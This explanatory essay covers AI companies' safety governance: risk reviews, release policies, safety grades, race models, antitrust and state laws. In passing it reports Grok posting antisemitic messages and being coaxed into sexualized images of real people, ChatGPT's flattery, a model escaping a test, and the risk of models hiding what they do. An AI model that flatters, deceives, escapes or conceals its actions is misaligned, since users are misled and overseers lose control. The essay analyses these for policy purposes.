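For years, teams of people at Meta had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of false information. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). The change would affect important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and rules on how people share content.

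Under the new system, a product team fills out a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists risks an AI has identified and requirements the team must meet before launch. According to TipRanks' summary of NPR's story, Meta said it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and automated only low-risk decisions. However, the documents indicated that the system affected sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

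Both descriptions could be accurate, since most changes to a large app are probably minor. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company can't have both speed and quality without more AI, since people can review only so much. She also said that people need to check these systems. Reviewers who no longer approve hundreds of trivial changes may have more time for the dangerous ones.

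But the system has to identify which changes are dangerous. Suppose product teams submit 1,000 changes, 20 of which carry a serious risk. If the questionnaire sends 15 of those 20 to human review, the other five launch without anyone outside the team looking at them, though Meta could truthfully say that people had reviewed most of the serious cases.

The answers come from a team that wants to launch, and its members may not know what a privacy or child-safety specialist would worry about. The automated checks in DevSecOps have an advantage because they examine the code rather than a developer's description of it. Meta could measure the problem by having specialists review a random sample of the changes its system approved and publishing how often they disagreed with the approvals.

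The timing suggests that speed was not the only motive. Employees heard about the new process shortly after Meta ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech, according to NPR. Meta presented the change as an improvement to a program it had spent more than $8 billion on. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required the company to review product updates for privacy since 2012, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. That may be why Meta automated the reviews instead of dropping them. An outside rule can keep a review in place while the company reduces the human judgment involved.

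US school districts suing over the effects of social media on young people alleged, in filings made public in November 2025, that Meta had ended an internal study after getting unwelcome results. The study, which began in 2020 under the name Project Mercury, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed. That objection has some basis, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better, but Meta could have improved the study if it wanted the answer.

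### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in its account of its AI safety policies that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

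In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing with users in India without the board's approval, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing reporting by The New Yorker and The New York Times, OpenAI's directors were not formally told. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

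Microsoft changed its public account of its chatbot tests in India. In February 2023, after a version of the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Microsoft was describing earlier tests and did not disclose the one with GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company eventually confirmed that they had.

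Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered strange behavior from Microsoft's chatbot in a small test months before the wider launch. Microsoft may have seen the test as part of development, but for users it differed little from a release. Small tests are a sensible way to find such problems, and this one might have helped the safety reviewers. However, users' complaints did not lead Microsoft to fix the problem before the chatbot reached a larger audience.

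Microsoft wrote in the same account of its policies that the board's review process had covered GPT-4. This was true, but Microsoft gave no indication that some of the public had used the model before the board approved it. The board could reject a model only if someone submitted it, and Microsoft ran Bing on its own computers. A technical control would have been stronger, such as requiring a key from both companies before the model could answer the public. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so punishing a breach would have been awkward.

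### xAI's policy and its releases

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after a change to its instructions. xAI published a finished risk policy in August too, having put out a draft in February, so its best model was already on sale before the company had settled its own conditions for release.

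One of those conditions was a numerical limit, which outsiders can check more easily than a promise to be careful, but it was very easy to meet. Under the August policy, xAI could deploy a model as long as it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will state something it apparently believes is false when given a reason to lie.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes tests of whether the model refused to help with serious crimes, including making weapons, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children. xAI concluded that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk". That is a weak claim for risks of this kind, since it would be true of safeguards that stopped 51% of the harm. The refusal rate that OpenAI published for Astra was more useful, because readers could see how much was left for other safeguards to catch.

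xAI's documentation had improved by April 2026. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) separates malicious use from loss of control and includes tests, run under the company's risk framework, for help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. Google covers similar subjects, which makes the two companies easier to compare.

In the worst failure of Grok's safeguards during this period, around the start of 2026, X users got it to produce sexualized images of real people, including some of children. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. The model card for Grok 4 Fast had listed child sexual abuse material first among the requests that model was supposed to refuse. The card covered a different model from the one that made the images, so it wasn't necessarily wrong. But many users know the whole service as Grok, and they couldn't tell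 from one model's good result whether the image generator was safe.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot publishes the weights of its best models, so anyone can download them and run them without the company's filters. Moonshot also cannot withdraw a model after release, so its safety work has to change the model itself beforehand.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, had few effective safeguards against use for hacking and helped with attacks without objecting. The British and American government institutes that test AI, UK AISI and CAISI, evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and set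 a new high for models with public weights.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that October, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Few safety decisions in the industry have such a clearly measured effect on capability. Moonshot gave up some of a capability that customers could have measured and wanted, including those who use hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems.

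The removal lowered the model's score on the test by only 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81%, but that doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. The public still received a model much better at hacking than the previous one, though less dangerous than the one Moonshot could have released.

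Removing material from training is harder to undo than a filter, but it isn't permanent. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could still train the model on hacking. A score on the unmodified model therefore doesn't show how well it is protected against a determined attacker. A better test would measure the time and money needed to restore the missing ability. The decision also depended on Moonshot's own judgment, and the company has made no public commitment to do the same with its next model.

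### How outsiders grade the companies

The broadest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the scale of American school grades. These are the results for the five largest American developers it covered:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
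|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Since the previous edition in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The letter grades exaggerate some differences. xAI got an F with a score of 0.65, while the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud got a D- with 0.87.

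The Future of Life Institute's indicator *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether a company has published tests for a particular danger, how detailed they are, and whether the results include a comparison with people or other AI models. Some entries list dozens of hacking exercises and the pages where readers can find them, while others contain only the word "None". The indicator is a fair way to compare what companies disclose, but it cannot show whether a manager read the results before launch or whether anyone could have stopped the release because of them.

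Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without changing its products. Rewarding disclosure makes some sense, because outsiders need the information. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The index also came out before the long report on Gemini 4 Argon, and it does not cover Microsoft or Moonshot. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its choice of indicators may reflect its own priorities, although the outside panel gives the grades.

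The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies would find it harder to improve their results on this measure by publishing longer reports, because anyone can compare the old commitments with the new ones.

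The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside evaluators. The same month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The ranking may still have accurately reflected the quality of OpenAI's tests, but it did not indicate that the company could not safely contain the models it was testing.

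## Laws and agreements among competitors

A company that holds back a model loses sales and research time, while everyone shares any gain in safety, which may be small if its rivals carry on. Karnofsky gave this as a reason for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI's clause about competitors reflects the same concern. Companies could instead agree to slow down together, or a government could require all of them to.

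### Two companies deciding whether to slow down

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down for safety work and continuing at full speed. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (a payoff of 3 each) than race (2 each). But A does better by continuing whether B slows down (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both continue and end up with 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the AI industry in the summer of 2026.

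If A writes itself a rule about slowing down, the payoffs stay the same, so its managers still have the same reason to break it. A penalty changes the payoffs. If any company that continues is fined 1.5 points, A gets 2.5 by continuing alone and 0.5 by continuing alongside B. Slowing down is then better for A whatever B does, and A can expect B to slow down too because B faces the same fine. The expected penalty has to be more than one point, so a three-point fine won't work if the company thinks it has only a 25% chance of paying it.

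A company's financial incentives can also change without a law. Customer pressure changed Microsoft's in 2001 and 2002, when Gartner and the Air Force threatened its sales. Such pressure works best on faults that customers can see and that affect them, which is seldom true of a model's ability to help a stranger make a weapon.

An accident may also hurt the company that caused it more than anyone else. Suppose the public would be especially harsh on a company that raced ahead while its rival was being careful, so that continuing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. Each company then wants to slow down if the other does, so no fine is needed as long as each can tell that the other has slowed down. Amodei wants embedded assessors at every leading company partly because he considers them the key step in making any slowdown verifiable.

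Companies also compete with the same rivals repeatedly. If company A breaks an informal understanding with company B, it gains one point now but loses one in every later round in which B no longer cooperates. A's managers therefore have reason to keep the understanding unless they believe the race is about to end and the winner will take everything.

### What the race model adds

*Racing to the Precipice*, a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), describes a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

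A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team builds a safe AI, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much they mind losing, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times that amount, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

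se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ = 1, the report's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

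The payoff table shows that companies will race, and the model adds how far they will cut safety and what makes this worse. In these examples, the risk rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls as μ rises because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Less obviously, information can give a team more reason to gamble, if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. AI companies publish their test scores, so they are closest to the last column. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

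These percentages depend on simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, one team wins everything at a single moment, every increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. In the industry, the company in second place still has customers, and some safety work speeds up a launch, as Anthropic's filters did once its policy required them. But the model's teams risk a disaster even though they would lose as much as anyone, so a race can be dangerous even when every executive sincerely fears the result.

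### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

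*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. xAI was missing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134 in a copy of the list from the first day. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

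The statement is good evidence that people who run these companies believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing was easy because it committed none of them to do anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, it would close immediately. thezvi defended the vague wording because it let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down.

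An earlier open letter, in 2023, asked companies to stop training their largest models for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. The 2026 statement asked for less, but its signers had more power to act. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work.

On September 3, the lead sponsors of the state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to go further. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for an immediate agreement on the pace of development, negotiated jointly and open to independent verification. The sponsors did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Nine days later, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries set common safety standards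 and limits on the speed of development, though he warned that some of this would be legally difficult.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law complicates safety agreements among AI companies. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. Safety may be a poor defense even if a court considers it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

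A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. The risk is greater if each company signs a separate contract with an auditor who can trigger pauses, and greatest if the companies promise one another directly to pause. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

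On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They say slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement existed, and praising a rival's essay is not clearly an agreement. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since a company that loses an antitrust suit pays triple damages.

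Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. In October, the Trump administration called the bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

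Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and argued that companies could hold safety talks without it. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out.

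Guidance would help, such as a letter from the Justice Department stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Congress could prevent such suits with an antitrust exemption, though that might also protect ordinary collusion.

AI companies probably don't need an antitrust exemption for much of the useful cooperation on safety. They can tell one another how a model escaped from a test without discussing release dates. An agreement to limit their speed is legally much riskier. Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies wouldn't be conspiring if they were each obeying a law.

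### What the state laws and the EU code require

So far, lawmakers have mostly required companies to publish their plans and report accidents. California's SB 53 was the first such law. New York has opened registration for its RAISE Act, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

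| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Summary required where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
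| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who assess or manage serious risks | General state labor law | Signers promise not to retaliate |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. No other state had required one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

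The state fines are too small to change the payoffs. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If a week's delay would cost it $100 million, it would save money by launching and paying the fine. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which could easily outweigh the gain from an early launch.

The state laws may matter more for the support they give employees who raise safety concerns inside a company. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. A safety manager who wants to delay a launch can therefore ask the company's lawyers for support, and executives who overrule both will leave a record that the attorney general could obtain. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even when the company has broken no rule of its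 own. That protection might help an employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast. The law less clearly protects conversations with a private evaluator such as METR, which were at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

### How OpenAI rewrote its commitments

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second safety policy alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the new policy to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The policy covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

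OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but because of the law, its new document covers a similar subject, "harmful manipulation", which is one of the risks listed in the EU code. This adds little testing. The document has detailed tiers for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI says it may handle better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

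The new document also leaves out the clause that lets OpenAI relax safeguards in response to a rival. It says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This rule is stricter as written, but OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable and could still take competitors into account.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new document that the company has designated as its framework under SB 53. The company must present important changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, remains in force for practices that go beyond the law. But because it is not the designated framework, the state may find it harder to punish OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only there.

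### Objections to disclosure laws

These laws let each company write its own standard. Because a company can be fined for breaking its promises, it has a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. In its new framework, OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and will use "appropriate" safeguards. A standard can also be precise but weak, like xAI's limit on lying.

Defenders reply that lawmakers don't know enough to set detailed technical standards, and that anything they wrote would soon be out of date. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its rules. These are good reasons to start with disclosure but less convincing reasons to stop there, because competition gives every company a motive to write a standard it can already meet. Illinois's auditors may help, but an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework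 will pass a company that follows a weak one.

Compliance can also take time from more useful safety work. The people who write the reports and decide which incidents must be reported might otherwise be testing models. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that managers will favor the paperwork because it is easier to check. However, SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford to hire people for compliance. OpenAI also met two sets of rules with one document. There is little evidence yet on whether testing has suffered.

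There is also little enforcement to judge the laws by. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the group could not sue.

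### Government power to stop a release

In June 2026, Amodei argued that publishing plans was no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. This power would cover every company, including those that would never agree to it. OpenAI made a milder proposal that month, asking for federal law to adopt recent and pending state rules, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

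*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, objected that such a power could protect established companies, much as costly approval rules can keep generic drugs off the market. This is a serious concern, particularly for developers that publish their weights and can't withdraw a model afterward. Lawmakers could reduce it by testing only the most capable models and having the government pay for the tests.

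The Trump administration was delaying AI model releases without clear public rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. Nolan also reports that the government kept its framework for reviewing models private. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to create civilian oversight, argued that an agency that the public can question should make these decisions. Companies can't prepare for a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to competitors.

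At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Until it does, a company that breaks the accord to get ahead of the other five will face no legal penalty.

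## How far the history of software security applies to AI

Microsoft probably made its products more secure after 2002, which is a hopeful precedent for AI companies. But Microsoft had advantages that AI companies have only in part: its customers noticed the failures, its engineers could fix flaws one at a time, and no rival was close enough for a delay to hurt it much.

### Feedback from failures

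Customers hit by the worms of 2001 knew it quickly. But someone who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon will hide it, so the company may not find out until there is an attack, and perhaps not even then. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but the causes of a large AI failure may be too unclear to learn from.

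Security failures weren't always visible either. The login flaw that Andrew Harris reported at Microsoft caused no obvious trouble for years. The law also made some failures more visible. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how California in 2002 became the first state to make companies report breaches of personal information. People then learned of thefts they would otherwise never have heard about, and sued.

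Laws on reporting AI incidents could have a similar effect. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal, borrowed from aviation, to separate incident reports from legal liability and have an independent authority investigate. But these laws help only when somebody notices the incident. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but they might never notice and report a model that hides what it is doing.

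### Counting and fixing flaws

A developer can fix a buffer overflow by changing a few lines of code and then test that the flaw is gone, but an unwanted tendency in a model has no such lines to change. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial. Training a model out of one habit can also change others.

It can also be hard to know what to count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a health-care program that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were and identify those who needed extra care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't realize that their measure was hiding it. A test of a model's honesty could mislead its developers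 in the same way.

But security is harder to measure than a count of fixed flaws makes it seem. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's figures for the defender, 100,000 bugs and 10%, don't follow from his assumptions, but his conclusion still holds.) People trying to get past a model's safeguards have the same advantage, since they need only one method that works.

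Anderson saw a partial solution in improvements that can remove a whole class of bugs at once. A better compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program, might eliminate half of the dangerous bugs. AI developers have no equally reliable way to fix a model's behavior.

Security engineers can do more about the ordinary software around the model than about the model itself. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system, not the model. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view because it involved stolen credentials and failed isolation, problems security engineers have long experience with. The lessons of software security apply almost directly to isolating models and protecting their weights.

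### Patches, rollbacks and released weights

An AI company that runs its models on its own computers can correct a mistake faster than Microsoft could in 2003, when the Blaster worm spread because many customers hadn't installed a month-old patch. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT for everyone in about a day.

This advantage disappears when a company publishes a model's weights. Microsoft couldn't force anyone to install a patch either, but most Windows customers wanted the protection. Someone who downloaded a model to carry out attacks has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

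Patches and rollbacks also can't undo harm that a model does before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Microsoft could leave its final security review until shortly before shipping because an unfinished copy of Windows on a developer's computer posed little danger to outsiders. An AI company needs to do some of its checks before training or internal use, and the SDL offers much less guidance for those stages.

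### Who bears the cost of a failure

Anderson mainly argued that security often fails because of bad incentives, even when the technology is available. He compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

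Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the people who could protect a system don't suffer if it fails. The banks he compared may have differed in other ways, but his explanation also fits Microsoft, which changed its approach when customers threatened to leave.

Customers are less likely to put this pressure on AI companies when the harm falls on someone else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but barely $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. A business that buys access to an AI model will pay to keep its own data private, but has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a weapon.

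Legal liability could make the company pay for that harm, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore lose shareholders money, even though it would be well worth its cost to the public. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the harm it caused. Courts could use them to make smaller accidents more expensive, but only after such accidents happen.

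### The market for lemons

Even customers who want a safe product may not be able to recognize one. Anderson explained this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones (the lemons) are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if buyers can't tell a safer AI model from a less safe one, the company that spent more on safety can't charge more for its model.

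Independent certification is the usual remedy, but how well it works depends on who pays. The US government once did its own security evaluations of the products it would rely on. Under a later European system, vendors paid for the evaluations and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The international Common Criteria kept this arrangement, and Anderson found it unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputes he had worked on. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have the same problem if AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

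*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the market for lemons with 330 people and simulated AI systems. Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned money for correct answers. They could make each decision themselves or choose one of ten AI systems to make it for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw a label showing each system's test accuracy, but a third of the lemons also had a high score.

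| Lemons among the ten systems | Good systems with a high score | Lemons with a high score | Chance that a system with a high score is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The labels helped participants avoid lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The labels helped much less when nine of the ten systems were lemons. Another group had full information about that market but still gave the AI only about 58% of the decisions, and so earned around 20% less than they could have.

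This experiment is good evidence that a simple, imperfect label can help buyers. But it concerned accuracy, and participants learned immediately whether each answer was right and lost money when it was wrong. A customer comparing safeguards against biological weapons gets no such feedback. Even a perfect label wouldn't give that customer a financial reason to choose the safer model.

### What customers reward

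Companies evidently think some buyers care about safety. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly promote their safety measures to distinguish themselves from competitors. This marketing doesn't show that customers pay more for safer models, and many ChatGPT users disliked the less flattering GPT-5.

Business customers could demand more in their contracts, but AI vendors often limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, these limits push the remaining risk onto the businesses that use AI and then onto consumers. Much like the customers of the British banks, those businesses bear the risk of failures that the vendor is better able to prevent.

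### What insurers reward

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful companies less, but so far many have chosen to avoid the risk. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In 2026, more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard versions, which together exclude bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

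An insurance exclusion leaves a company to pay for its own losses, which might make the company more careful. But the exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it doesn't reward any particular safeguard.

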